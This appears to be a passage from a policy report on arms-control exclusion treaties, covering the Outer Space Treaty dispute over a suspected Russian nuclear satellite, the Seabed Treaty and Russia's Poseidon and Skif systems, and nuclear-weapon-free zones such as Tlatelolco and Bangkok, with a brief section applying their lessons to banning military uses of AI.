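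Putin denied the American claim and said Russia opposed putting nuclear weapons in space. On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan put a draft resolution to the UN Security Council. The draft reaffirmed Article IV and also called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit, which the treaty does not forbid. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia, a permanent member, vetoed it.

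Russia and China had first proposed an amendment calling for a ban on all weapons in space. It failed, with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention. Russia argued that the American draft singled out weapons of mass destruction and left other weapons unrestricted. Article IV does make that distinction, but this was a poor reason for refusing to reaffirm it. The veto showed that the Security Council could not act on a suspected breach by one of its permanent members. It did not change Russia's obligations or prove that Russia was building the weapon.

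### The dispute in 2026

In November 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency again reported that Russia was developing a nuclear-armed satellite, and warned that thousands of satellites could suddenly be lost or degraded (David 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). Three days later German media said that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch such a satellite, Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. It had reportedly been fully built and kept near Moscow for several years, and could be in space within 60 days.

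These reports are specific, but their strength is hard to judge. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, notes that they variously say Russia "could" launch, that Western services "assume" it intends to, and that it "apparently plans" to. They do not preserve the analysts' own wording of their confidence. Cole's *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* quotes Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, as saying there was no evidence of Russia putting "anything nuclear in orbit". The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports propaganda and said that Russia strictly observes the treaty.

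A separate convention, in force since 1976, requires states to give the UN each satellite's basic orbit and general function. Russia now withholds this information for its defence ministry's satellites, citing a domestic law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Militarnyi's *Russia Ends 60-Year Practice of Reporting Military Satellites to UN* (2026) reports that the first satellite left out was Cosmos 2600, launched on 5 February. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks launches, considers this a violation of the convention. The practical loss is modest, because other countries can still see the launches and "general function" never revealed much about a payload.

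The reasoning of 1966 no longer fits the weapon in question, because one undetected violation would now matter a great deal. Bombarding the Earth from orbit takes many bombs, but a state that wants to wreck satellites may need only one. A nuclear explosion in orbit would release a burst of radiation, and electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field would go on damaging electronics for weeks to years. In July 1962, an American nuclear test called Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. There are now about 15,800 working satellites, according to a European Space Agency estimate cited in Cotterell's *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (2026).

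Porteous argues that verification no longer faces technical obstacles, only political ones. Specialists who met in Geneva were more cautious, calling it "challenging but increasingly feasible" and doubting that any single method would be enough. An inspecting satellite could fly close to a suspect one and look for radiation from a warhead. Danagoulian proposes using spallation, in which protons already present in space knock particles out of atomic nuclei in the weapon. X-raying a satellite would take two spacecraft lined up on either side of it, so the owner would probably have to cooperate. A gamma-ray detector could work without the owner's cooperation, but the inspecting satellite's approach might look like the start of an attack.

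Inspecting payloads on the ground would avoid that danger, but it would bring back the secrecy problem that stopped inspections in the 1960s. Most of the Geneva participants thought reopening the treaty was unrealistic. They preferred to start with fuller registration and shared tracking data, neither of which can show what a satellite carries.

### The Moon Agreement

The UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the Moon Agreement, in December 1979. It repeats the ban on bases and weapons tests, forbids any threat or use of force on the Moon, and opens facilities there to other parties without requiring reciprocity. It also declares the Moon's natural resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits the parties to set up an international system to govern mining when it is about to become feasible.

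The Moon Agreement has had 17 parties since Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024. The United States, Russia and China have never signed it, and France and India have signed but not ratified it. None of the parties has sent people into space on its own rocket, so the agreement binds almost no country able to break its rules.

Buono blames the Moon Agreement's failure on the dispute over resources, which the United States and the Soviet Union both insisted on a right to exploit. The military clauses would have added few new restrictions, because both countries had already accepted most of them in 1967. Both also accepted the Antarctic mining ban, but they kept a veto there, whereas under the Moon Agreement they would have had to accept in advance an international system that nobody had yet designed.

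### Why there have been no bombs in orbit

No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. One explanation is that such weapons had little military use. A 1946 study for the US military concluded that satellites would be most valuable for reconnaissance, weather prediction and communications. In 1958 Eisenhower's science advisers dismissed even the more sober proposals for weapons in space. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in 1962 that orbiting nuclear weapons was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future. Missiles on land and in submarines could already deliver nuclear weapons. The historian Walter McDougall, quoted by Buono, called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space free of weapons.

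Yet orbital bombs had serious advocates. The US Air Force wanted to research them, and in 1962 the Joint Chiefs argued that they might soon compete with missiles launched from land and sea. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought they might strengthen deterrence by making a surprise attack less likely to succeed. Buono attributes the advocates' defeat partly to doubts about the bombs' usefulness, but also to public revulsion after Starfish Prime, fear of starting another arms race, and the US government's wish to present its spy satellites as peaceful.

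There is one good example of the treaty's wording hindering a weapon. The Joint Chiefs had wanted an exception for orbiting nuclear-armed interceptors that would destroy incoming missiles. When the *New York Times* reported in June 1967 that the Pentagon was planning such a system, the State Department concluded internally that it would violate the treaty. It is unknown whether the system would otherwise have been built.

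Doubts about the military value of orbital bombs were two decades old when states signed the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused them. It seems more likely that low military value made the ban easy to accept, and that the ban then made it politically harder to try again. Half a century without a bomb in orbit cannot show which mattered more, since either one would explain it.

A nuclear anti-satellite weapon is a better test of the treaty because its military value may be high. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) finds that Soviet and Russian planners have long planned to destroy American satellites as part of a nuclear war. Participants in Geneva suggested further motives, including the growth of large satellite constellations with military uses and the prospect of missile defences in space. If Russia launches the weapon, the treaty will have failed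 once a major power had a strong reason to break it. If Sputnik-S exists and has stayed in storage for years, technical trouble or the risk to Russia's own satellites could explain the delay as easily as the treaty could.

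## The Seabed Treaty

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the floor of the open ocean. When states signed it, nobody was known to have put such weapons there, and the United States, which did much to shape the text, had no plans to. The treaty is therefore relevant to whether states gain anything by giving up a use of a technology that none of them has adopted.

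### What the treaty forbids

Article I of the *Seabed Treaty* (1971) commits the parties not to "emplant or emplace" these weapons on or under the seabed beyond a coastal zone 12 nautical miles wide. It also bans launching installations and other facilities "specifically designed for storing, testing or using" them, so an empty launcher would breach the treaty. According to an American options paper from early 1969, which the arms control official Gerard Smith forwarded in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, covering launchers would limit how far a state could prepare before leaving the treaty, make evasion less likely to succeed, and avoid disputes like the one over the Soviet orbital bombardment system.

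Within the 12-mile zone, a state may put nuclear weapons on the seabed off its own coast, and an ally may put them beneath that state's territorial waters if the state consents. Other states may not put them in the zone without that consent.

### From demilitarisation to a nuclear ban

In August 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed reserving the seabed for peaceful purposes. *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the two drafts that followed at the disarmament talks in Geneva. On 18 March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed banning all military use of the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast and opening all installations there to reciprocal inspection. The American draft of 22 May banned only weapons of mass destruction, but the ban applied from three miles off the coast.

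The United States rejected full demilitarisation partly because it used listening arrays on the ocean floor to detect submarines and considered them essential to its defence. When senior officials of the Committee of Principals discussed a seabed ban in May 1968, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether the Soviets knew about SOSUS, the main network of these arrays. An admiral replied that they did.

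The United States also argued that nobody could verify a ban on all military activity. *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) pointed out that an inspector might need specially built equipment to enter an installation at great depth.

The superpowers had thus exchanged their usual positions on inspection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in views attached to *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* (Ware, 1969), wanted no inspection article. They noted that the United States had more installations on the seabed than any other nation, while the Soviets had "little or nothing" to inspect. Ware acknowledged that this reversed the Pentagon's long-held view that every arms control agreement should provide for inspection. In *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, the two White House aides asked whether the government really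 wanted to request less inspection than the Russians would accept. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between proof and secrecy fits the episode well, with the United States as the side that had more to hide.

On 19 August 1969 the Soviet Union offered to settle for a ban on weapons of mass destruction if the United States accepted the 12-mile limit. The Pentagon had resisted that limit because it hoped to trade recognition of wider territorial seas for free passage through straits. The United States agreed anyway, and the Soviet Union conceded that verification would not include access to installations. The two governments presented a joint draft on 7 October. After three revisions, the UN General Assembly approved it in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, with France and Ecuador abstaining. The treaty took effect on 18 May 1972.

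### The verification ladder

Article III sets out a series of steps for a state that suspects a breach.

1. It may observe another party's activities on the seabed beyond the coastal zone, as long as it does not interfere with them.
2. If reasonable doubts remain, it and the responsible state must consult.
3. If consultation fails, it must notify the other parties, and those concerned must cooperate on further checks "as may be agreed", which can include inspection.
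4. If a serious question still remains, it may take the matter to the UN Security Council.

The first step adds little to what states could already do. The Joint Chiefs noted that international law allowed them to photograph an object on the seabed, X-ray it and measure what it emitted, though not to take it apart. According to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969), the American negotiator, James Leonard, said when he introduced the joint draft that the new right did not imply a right to enter an installation or a duty to disclose permitted activities.

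At the third step, a state that suspects a violation needs the owner's agreement to inspect an object. If it cannot find out who owns the object, even after asking the other parties, it may inspect the object itself but must invite states in the region to take part. At the fourth step, any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto action, as Russia did in the dispute over nuclear weapons in orbit.

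FAS's account mentions no case in which a party went beyond observation, but it records the conclusions of three review conferences. The first, in 1977, found that the treaty's first five years had demonstrated its effectiveness. The second, in 1983, called it an important and effective measure. The third, in 1989, confirmed the earlier results and agreed that the next would meet no earlier than 1996. These conclusions are little evidence of how well the verification system works, since a treaty that nobody tries to break will look effective however weak its checks are.

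American officials had never expected to find every weapon. An intelligence estimate of August 1968, summarised in the paper that Smith forwarded, judged that the United States could probably detect weapons under the open ocean before a substantial number became operational. It added that a small number of missiles would probably go unnoticed for some time and that the chance of finding unattended nuclear mines was minimal. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, told the Committee of Principals much the same. Rusk remarked that this sounded like the problem with the Outer Space Treaty. The government defended accepting the risk much as it had for that treaty, arguing that seabed launchers would be large and hard to conceal and that one or two weapons would not be worth a violation. The Joint Chiefs disagreed and called the country's means of detection inadequate.

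### What the wording lets through

The largest exemption is for submarines, which carried nuclear missiles before the treaty and still do. Leonard said in Geneva that submarines and other vehicles able to navigate in the water above the seabed would not violate the treaty, even if they were anchored to the seabed or resting on it. The treaty also does not ban conventional weapons or listening arrays. A launcher designed for nuclear weapons is still banned, even if it can also fire conventional ones.

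Negotiators had more trouble with machines that crawl along the seabed. In 1968 General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, listed several ideas under study, including a crawler called Turtle and a system of missile tunnels called Rocksite. None was in the Pentagon's five-year programme, but the Chiefs wanted to keep the option of mobile weapons and proposed banning only "fixed" ones. Soviet negotiators asked to remove the word "fixed". Smith (1969), in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, warned that few countries would support an exemption for crawlers.

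The United States gave way in *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969), agreeing to delete "fixed" if the negotiating record made clear that submersibles counted as ships. If asked, diplomats could add that the term did not include vehicles that move only in contact with the seabed. On this reading, the treaty would ban a nuclear-armed crawler beyond 12 miles but allow a submarine lying beside it with the same warheads.

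### Poseidon and Skif

Poseidon is a Russian underwater drone with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead, designed to cross an ocean and strike the coast. In late October 2025, Vladimir Putin announced that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run for a time. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the Khabarovsk, a submarine built to carry Poseidon, began sea trials in August 2026. The submarine can reportedly carry six of the drones, each with a range of 10,000 kilometres.

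The treaty does not apply if a submarine launches the Poseidon drone and the drone travels directly to its target, because nobody has placed anything on the seabed. Poseidon would come closer to the ban if it waited motionless somewhere in the ocean until it received a signal, which the Russian military analyst Dmitry Boltenkov told the newspaper Izvestia it could do. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed his comments in *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026) and reported that tests were continuing.

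A Poseidon hovering in the water would still be outside the treaty. If it waited on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast, Russia could cite Leonard's statement that vehicles able to navigate above the seabed count as ships. But Leonard also said the treaty banned nuclear mines anchored to the seabed or laid on it, and an unattended warhead waiting for a signal is much like a mine. Article I bans placing "any nuclear weapons" on the seabed, and Poseidon is a weapon as well as a vehicle. The case for a violation seems stronger, though not conclusive. The case would be stronger still if Russia built a cradle on the seabed to hold the drone, since that would be a facility designed to store a nuclear weapon.

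How long a submarine stayed on the seabed might also matter. In 1968 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked officials to work out how long one could sit there under a ban. Rusk thought a submarine with a fixed anchorage would have trouble complying. The final text contains no time limit.

Skif is legally simpler, though there is little public information about it. Press reports describe it as a Russian ballistic missile that would sit on the seabed until launched on command. If it has a nuclear warhead and sits beyond the coastal zone, Article I covers both the missile and its launcher. Within 12 miles of the Russian coast, it would be legal.

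Countries can dispute where that coastal zone lies, because they measure it from baselines that can enclose large bays and seas. In 1969 American officials worried about the Soviet claim that the White Sea was internal waters, and the Joint Chiefs feared a similar claim to the much larger Sea of Okhotsk. A missile could therefore be far from land and still, in Russia's view, be outside the treaty. A launcher built only for conventional missiles would be legal anywhere, but other states might be unable to identify it as such without access to it, which Article III does not give them.

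### Who has joined

The treaty had 94 parties in May 2014, including the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, China and India. The other four nuclear-armed states, France, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, are not parties. France's absence has probably mattered little so far, because France bases most of its nuclear weapons on submarines, which the treaty permits.

American officials in 1969 did not expect China to join the treaty and were willing to go ahead anyway. They reasoned that a Chinese deployment on the seabed would be no more dangerous with a treaty than without one, and that existing American forces could deter it. China joined in 1991. Some exclusion treaties can therefore begin without every important state, if the members do not need the forbidden weapon to respond to a state that deploys it.

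### An empty gesture or a cheap precaution

There is a good case that the treaty accomplished very little. According to the paper that Smith forwarded, the United States had no plans to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, and such weapons did not appear cost-effective. The State Department assured US allies that the ban would not affect submarine surveillance or missile submarines. Article V committed the parties to negotiate further measures against an arms race on the seabed, but no second treaty has followed.

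The argument for the treaty is that states should ban a weapon while they would give up little by doing so. The State Department warned in May 1969 that agreement might be impossible "once deployments had started". William Foster, Smith's predecessor, had told the Committee of Principals that preventing armament was usually much easier than disarming. Another concern was that countries with only a few weapons might use crude nuclear mines on the seabed for blackmail in a local conflict.

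The Joint Chiefs' opposition is some evidence that the treaty was more than symbolic. They argued that the United States might one day need seabed weapons, that it led in marine technology, and that it had easier access to the deep oceans than the Soviet Union. They expected the treaty to constrain future governments. The options paper listed as a disadvantage that an agreement would "politically" foreclose the use of seabed weapons even if the country came to need them.

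The treaty is legally easy to leave. A party may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. But it must describe those events to the other parties and the Security Council, which would draw attention to its plans. The 1968 intelligence estimate predicted that a state no longer willing to accept the ban would withdraw openly, probably after preparing in secret, rather than stay in the treaty and try to evade it.

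Neither judgement of the treaty is easy to prove. Submarines can hide and move, so states may have had no reason to want weapons on the seabed, with or without a ban. But the treaty also placed very little burden on states, and even a small chance that it prevented a deployment could justify it. If Russia has deployed Skif beyond the coastal zone, the treaty has failed to prevent the kind of deployment it was meant to ban.

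### Giving up a use of AI before any state has it

The Seabed Treaty gives some support to banning AI from uses that no state has yet adopted. No state would have to dismantle a working system, and opponents of the ban would have to defend a hypothetical need, as the Joint Chiefs did in 1969. Delay could make agreement harder, because governments would probably insist on exemptions for AI already in service. The treaty left the listening arrays legal because the United States already relied on them.

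Those exemptions could leave an AI rule with little effect. States lost little by giving up seabed missiles because submarines did the same job, and the danger from nuclear missiles at sea hardly changed. An agreement to give up one use of AI will likewise be easy to sign but do little to reduce the risk if a permitted system produces the same result. The American officials who prepared the 1969 draft compared different versions of Article I against a list of weapons and activities, noting which ones each would ban. People drafting an AI exclusion could do the same with systems that armed forces are considering, to find out early whether the rule covers any that matter.

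Early closure also depends on whether a state could break the rule secretly. A large deployment on the seabed would have required construction that others had a fair chance of seeing, so a government that wanted one had reason to withdraw from the treaty openly and accept the political consequences. But a government could install forbidden software inside a closed military system without withdrawing, and it would face those consequences only if somebody found out.

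## Nuclear-weapon-free zones

Five treaties ban nuclear weapons from inhabited regions: Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Together they have 106 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. Each treaty therefore needs a separate agreement with the countries that have them. The history of the zones is largely about how much those countries were willing to promise.

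### The common design

In a nuclear-weapon-free zone, the states of a region promise not to make, acquire or test nuclear weapons, and not to let anyone else station them on their territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, checks the nuclear material in each member state. The five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) can sign separate protocols in which they promise to respect the zone and never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Diplomats call this last promise a negative security assurance.

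Nearly every country in the zones has also given up making nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The zones go further by banning their members from hosting another country's nuclear weapons. NATO governments read the Non-Proliferation Treaty as letting a state host an ally's weapons if the ally keeps control of them, and several of these governments host American bombs.

The IAEA is much better placed to check a government's promise not to build nuclear weapons than its promise not to host another country's. Inspectors measure the uranium and plutonium in the country's reactors, fuel plants and stores, so they have a fair chance of noticing if the government diverts some to make a bomb. They would almost certainly miss a warhead that a foreign navy brought into port, because it was never part of the host's own material.

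### The Treaty of Tlatelolco

The Latin American treaty, the Treaty of Tlatelolco, is named after the district of Mexico City where it opened for signature on 14 February 1967. Mexico had led the negotiations after the missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The preamble to the amended text, in ABACC's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2016), justifies the treaty on the grounds that nuclear weapons in any country of the region would make that country a target and set off a ruinous arms race.

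Article 1 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco bans testing, making and acquiring nuclear weapons, as well as "any form of possession", whether by the parties or by anyone on their behalf. It does not mention transit, the passage of foreign ships or aircraft carrying nuclear weapons.

Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and that has characteristics "appropriate for use for warlike purposes". The second condition matters because Article 18 permits nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, even with devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons". A party has to announce the explosion in advance and let international staff watch the preparations. Argentina and Brazil long insisted on their right to build nuclear explosives for peaceful use. They gave it up in 1991, in a bilateral agreement in which they acknowledged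 that nobody could tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a weapon. Because the 1967 treaty defined nuclear weapons partly by purpose, it had left room for nearly a quarter of a century for the technology it was supposed to exclude.

### Letting willing states go first

Negotiators disagreed about when the treaty should take effect. Mexico wanted it to bind each state as soon as that state ratified. Brazil wanted it to wait until everyone who mattered had joined. Article 29 satisfied both. It set four conditions for the treaty to enter into force:

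1. Every state in the region had to ratify it.
2. Every outside country with territory in the region had to ratify Protocol I, which applies the ban to that territory.
3. Every nuclear power had to ratify Protocol II, which contains the promise not to use nuclear weapons against the members.
4. The members had to conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA.

Any state could waive some or all of these conditions by declaration, and the treaty then bound that state even if it did not yet bind the others. Once the treaty was in force for eleven states, they could set up an agency to run it. They reached that number in 1969, and the agency, known by its Spanish initials as OPANAL, has worked from Mexico City ever since.

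The waiver let willing states go first, but it left them with a smaller zone, which turned out to matter in 1982. Until all four conditions were met, the zone covered only the members' own territory, territorial seas and airspace. Afterwards it would also include a huge area of the Atlantic and Pacific, reaching south to the 60th parallel, where the area covered by the Antarctic Treaty begins.

The four most important latecomers stayed out for different reasons. Argentina signed in 1967 but did not ratify. Brazil and Chile ratified the treaty but refused to waive its conditions, so it did not bind them. Cuba, which objected to American hostility and to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, did not sign until 1995. Meanwhile, Argentina and Brazil, the two countries in the region most capable of making a bomb, built uranium enrichment plants and kept international inspectors out.

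OPANAL's *Contribution of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2025) attributes the entry of Argentina, Brazil and Chile mainly to amendments that the members adopted in the early 1990s. The original treaty had let OPANAL's council arrange special inspections. Under the amended Article 16, only the IAEA can carry them out, though the council can request them. Argentina and Brazil had worried about losing industrial secrets from their enrichment plants, so they had reason to prefer fewer inspecting bodies. The parties eased Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between proof and secrecy by limiting who could inspect.

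The amendments probably mattered less than an earlier decision by Argentina and Brazil that they did not want the bomb. The two rivals seem to have asked for the changes afterwards, to make joining comfortable. Civilian governments had replaced the military ones in both countries by 1985, and their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants. In 1991 they created ABACC, a joint agency through which Argentine inspectors check Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. All three South American latecomers were full members of the treaty by 1994. Cuba ratified it in 2002, 35 years after it opened for signature, and all 33 states in the region were then members.

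### What OPANAL does

OPANAL has a conference of all its members, a council of five and a small secretariat. Each government sends it a report twice a year certifying that no prohibited activity has taken place on its territory. OPANAL does not carry out inspections. Many reports arrive late, which OPANAL blames on the number of ministries involved. In 2018 it introduced a standard one-page form, which requires little besides the certification, the period it covers and a signature. Since then, more states have reported on time.

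If the conference finds a violation that might endanger peace, it reports the violation to the UN Security Council, the General Assembly and the Organization of American States. As in Antarctica, other governments would then have to decide what to do.

Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse (2026), in *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order*, find that OPANAL's main value is informal. Because any member can raise a worry at its regular meetings, neighbours expect to discuss nuclear questions before they turn into mistrust. The evidence comes largely from interviews with officials who run the zones and might be expected to think well of them, though these officials were frank about weaknesses elsewhere. The African zone's commission has too few staff to check the reports it receives, and many of the governments it is meant to help do not understand what it is for.

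### Promises with conditions

All five nuclear-weapon states had ratified Tlatelolco's Protocol II by 1979. They have not all ratified the equivalent protocol for any other zone. Protocol II forbids reservations, which are statements that exempt a state from part of a treaty. Four of the five nevertheless attached "interpretative declarations", some of which OPANAL regards as reservations.

France and Russia do not recognise the large ocean zone. The United States, the United Kingdom and Russia reserved the right to set aside their promise not to use nuclear weapons if a member commits aggression with the support of a nuclear power or in support of one. OPANAL contests declarations by all of the five nuclear-weapon states except China.

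In 2014, OPANAL's members asked for a plan to get the declarations reviewed or withdrawn. The secretariat then drafted a separate proposal for each of the four governments. The proposal for Russia, for example, would have affirmed that the ocean zone involves no claim to sovereignty, which was meant to remove the legal objection to the zone. All four governments replied that their declarations remained valid and that they did not expect to change them.

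These exceptions are narrow, and no nuclear power has invoked one. But they weaken the promise when a member would most need it, in a war that has already drawn in a nuclear power.

### The five zones in 2026

The table shows the status as of April 2026, according to Samuel and colleagues. It covers only the nuclear-weapon states, although other countries with territory in a zone can also join some protocols, as the Netherlands did in Latin America.

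| Treaty and region | Opened | Parties | Protocol | Signed by | Ratified by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco (Latin America and the Caribbean) | 1967 | 33 | I: territories in the zone | US, UK, France | US, UK, France |
| | | | II: no use against members | All five | All five |
| Rarotonga (South Pacific) | 1985 | 14 | I: territories in the zone | US, UK, France | UK, France |
| | | | II: no use against members | All five | All except the US |
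| | | | III: no testing | All five | All except the US |
| Bangkok (Southeast Asia) | 1995 | 11 | No use against members or within the zone | None | None |
| Pelindaba (Africa) | 1996 | 43 | I: no use against members | All five | All except the US |
| | | | II: no testing | All five | All except the US |
| | | | III: territories in the zone | France | France |
| Semipalatinsk (Central Asia) | 2006 | 5 | No use against members | All five | All except the US |

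France's status under African Protocol III is in dispute. The United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties*, a status page from December 2020, lists France as having neither signed nor ratified it.

The United States is the only country that has signed a zone's protocol without ratifying it. The Obama administration sent the South Pacific and African protocols to the Senate in May 2011 and the Central Asian one in April 2015, but the Senate has approved none of them.

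Two members of the zones once had nuclear arsenals. South Africa secretly built a small one and dismantled it before the African treaty opened for signature. Kazakhstan inherited a large one from the Soviet Union and had given it up more than a decade before the Central Asian treaty. Both treaties made a return to nuclear weapons harder, but neither caused the disarmament.

Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China, tried to become a zone by itself. It declared its territory free of nuclear weapons in 1992 and later wrote the ban into national law. The nuclear-weapon states were sympathetic but would not give a single country a binding assurance because they feared setting a precedent. In 2012 they gave Mongolia political declarations instead.

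### Why nobody has signed the Bangkok protocol

Ten Southeast Asian states signed the Bangkok Treaty in December 1995, and it took effect in March 1997. It goes further than the other nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties in two ways. The zone includes the members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. Nuclear-weapon states that join the protocol would also promise not to use nuclear weapons anywhere in the zone, as well as not to use them against its members.

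Together, these terms could restrict how the nuclear powers fight each other. An American submarine in the zone could not launch a nuclear missile at a target outside it, and nobody could use a nuclear weapon against that submarine. The United Nations lists this restriction among the nuclear powers' objections, along with doubts about the passage of nuclear-powered ships. The nuclear powers also point out that the zone's exact boundary is uncertain, because its members and China have overlapping claims in the South China Sea. The United States added that the treaty was unclear about port calls by ships that might carry nuclear weapons.

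Some officials whom Samuel and colleagues interviewed thought the Southeast Asian governments had consulted the nuclear powers too little while drafting the treaty. The two sides resumed direct talks in 2011 after a long break, and by April 2012 the region's leaders were publicly looking forward to a signing. France, Russia and the United Kingdom then proposed reservations that the Southeast Asian governments would not accept, and the signing did not take place.

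ASEAN, the regional association whose members form the zone, made the delay worse because it wanted all five powers to sign together and without reservations. China had been willing for years to sign alone (Thai PBS World, 2024), but under this policy any one reluctant power could hold up the rest. Tlatelolco's negotiators had avoided this problem with the waiver. According to *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, published by ASEAN, the association's foreign ministers agreed only in July 2023 to explore letting individual powers sign first, provided they confirmed in writing that they would make no reservations.

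That has not yet led to a signature. Samuel and colleagues report that China has pledged to sign without reservations and that the United States is rumoured to be interested. The zone's governing commission was still reviewing progress in the discussions about signing when it met in Manila on 20 July 2026, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) in *Vice Minister for Foreign Affairs Participates in the Meeting*.

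A Chinese signature would have some value, though how much is uncertain. China already says that it will never use nuclear weapons first, or at all against countries that have none, so the promise to the members would restrict it little. The ban on use within the zone could restrict it more, because China bases missile submarines on Hainan island, and signing without reservations might bar them from firing from parts of the South China Sea even in retaliation. That would depend on where the zone ends, which the territorial dispute leaves unsettled.

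The nuclear powers accepted the Central Asian zone more readily. It has no coast, so transit by sea was not an issue, and its negotiators drew the boundary narrowly. Four of the five powers ratified its protocol within about 15 months of signing it. From these two cases, a zone that covers more seems to attract fewer commitments from outside states, so negotiators may have to narrow a rule to get powerful states to accept it.

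### Depth charges on the way to the Falklands

The zones leak mostly through ships and bases that belong to nuclear powers. A British case went undisclosed for 21 years.

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in April 1982. Some of the warships that Britain sent to retake them were carrying nuclear depth charges, which are anti-submarine bombs. Britain had ratified both Tlatelolco protocols in 1969 and had agreed to apply the ban to territories that included the Falklands. The government followed its usual policy of neither confirming nor denying that the weapons were there.

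The Ministry of Defence acknowledged the weapons in December 2003, after pressure from journalists. It said that Britain had never intended to use them and that the ships carrying them had not entered the territorial waters of the Falklands or of any South American country. In its view, Britain had therefore kept to the treaty. Argentina's president, Néstor Kirchner, demanded an apology.

The British legal argument is fairly strong, partly because of the waiver. The large ocean zone was not yet in force in 1982 because Argentina and Cuba had not ratified the treaty, Brazil and Chile had not waived its conditions, and France had not ratified Protocol I. The ban therefore stopped at the edge of territorial waters, and a fleet could carry nuclear weapons around the islands for weeks without breaking it. Britain's promise not to use nuclear weapons covered only parties to the treaty, so it did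 not protect Argentina, which had stayed outside to keep its options open.

The British fleet's 1982 voyage would be harder to defend today, because all the conditions for the full zone have been met since 2002 and it now formally includes the waters where the fleet operated. But Article 1 still does not mention transit, and states have a general right to sail the high seas. Verification is a bigger difficulty, since nobody outside the British government could have checked what the ships carried. OPANAL still has no means of inspecting a warship's magazine.

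### New Zealand's refusal

Article 5 of the South Pacific treaty forbids members from letting anyone station nuclear weapons on their territory, but each member can decide for itself whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft that may be carrying them. Australia continued to welcome American warships, while New Zealand did not.

In early 1985 the United States asked to send the destroyer USS *Buchanan* to New Zealand. The ship ran on conventional fuel but could carry nuclear depth charges, and the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny what was aboard. David Lange's government refused the visit because it could not be sure that the ship carried no nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its security commitments to New Zealand the following year. In 1987 New Zealand wrote its policy into law, allowing the prime minister to admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it has no nuclear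 weapons aboard.

New Zealand could not inspect the ship, just as OPANAL could not have inspected the British fleet, so it reversed the burden of proof and treated doubt as a reason to refuse entry. This worked because the visitor wanted access to New Zealand's harbours, and New Zealand was willing to lose an ally's protection by refusing it. Few governments would accept that loss, and Australia's choice suggests that a treaty requiring it would have had fewer members.

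The dispute faded because President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships in 1991, a decision that had little to do with the zone. Visits then became much easier to approve, and an American destroyer, USS *Sampson*, visited New Zealand in 2016.

### Diego Garcia

Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean atoll with a large American base, is part of the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain governs and Mauritius claims. The map attached to the African treaty includes the archipelago in the zone, with a note that this does not prejudge who owns it.

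Britain signed the African protocols but stated that it did not accept the inclusion of the Chagos Islands and had no obligations there. The United States took the same position on its base on Diego Garcia, the largest of the islands. Russia responded that it could not regard islands with a nuclear power's base on them as free of nuclear weapons, and it excluded them from its own promise. The three nuclear powers therefore agree, for opposite reasons, that the rule does not apply to the islands, which might be where it matters most in the zone. Neither the American nor the British government says whether there have been nuclear weapons on Diego Garcia, though American bombers able to carry them have used its runway.

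Samuel and colleagues treat Diego Garcia as the clearest example of a gap in the African zone's institutions. The zone's commission has no established procedure for raising the conduct of an outside state.

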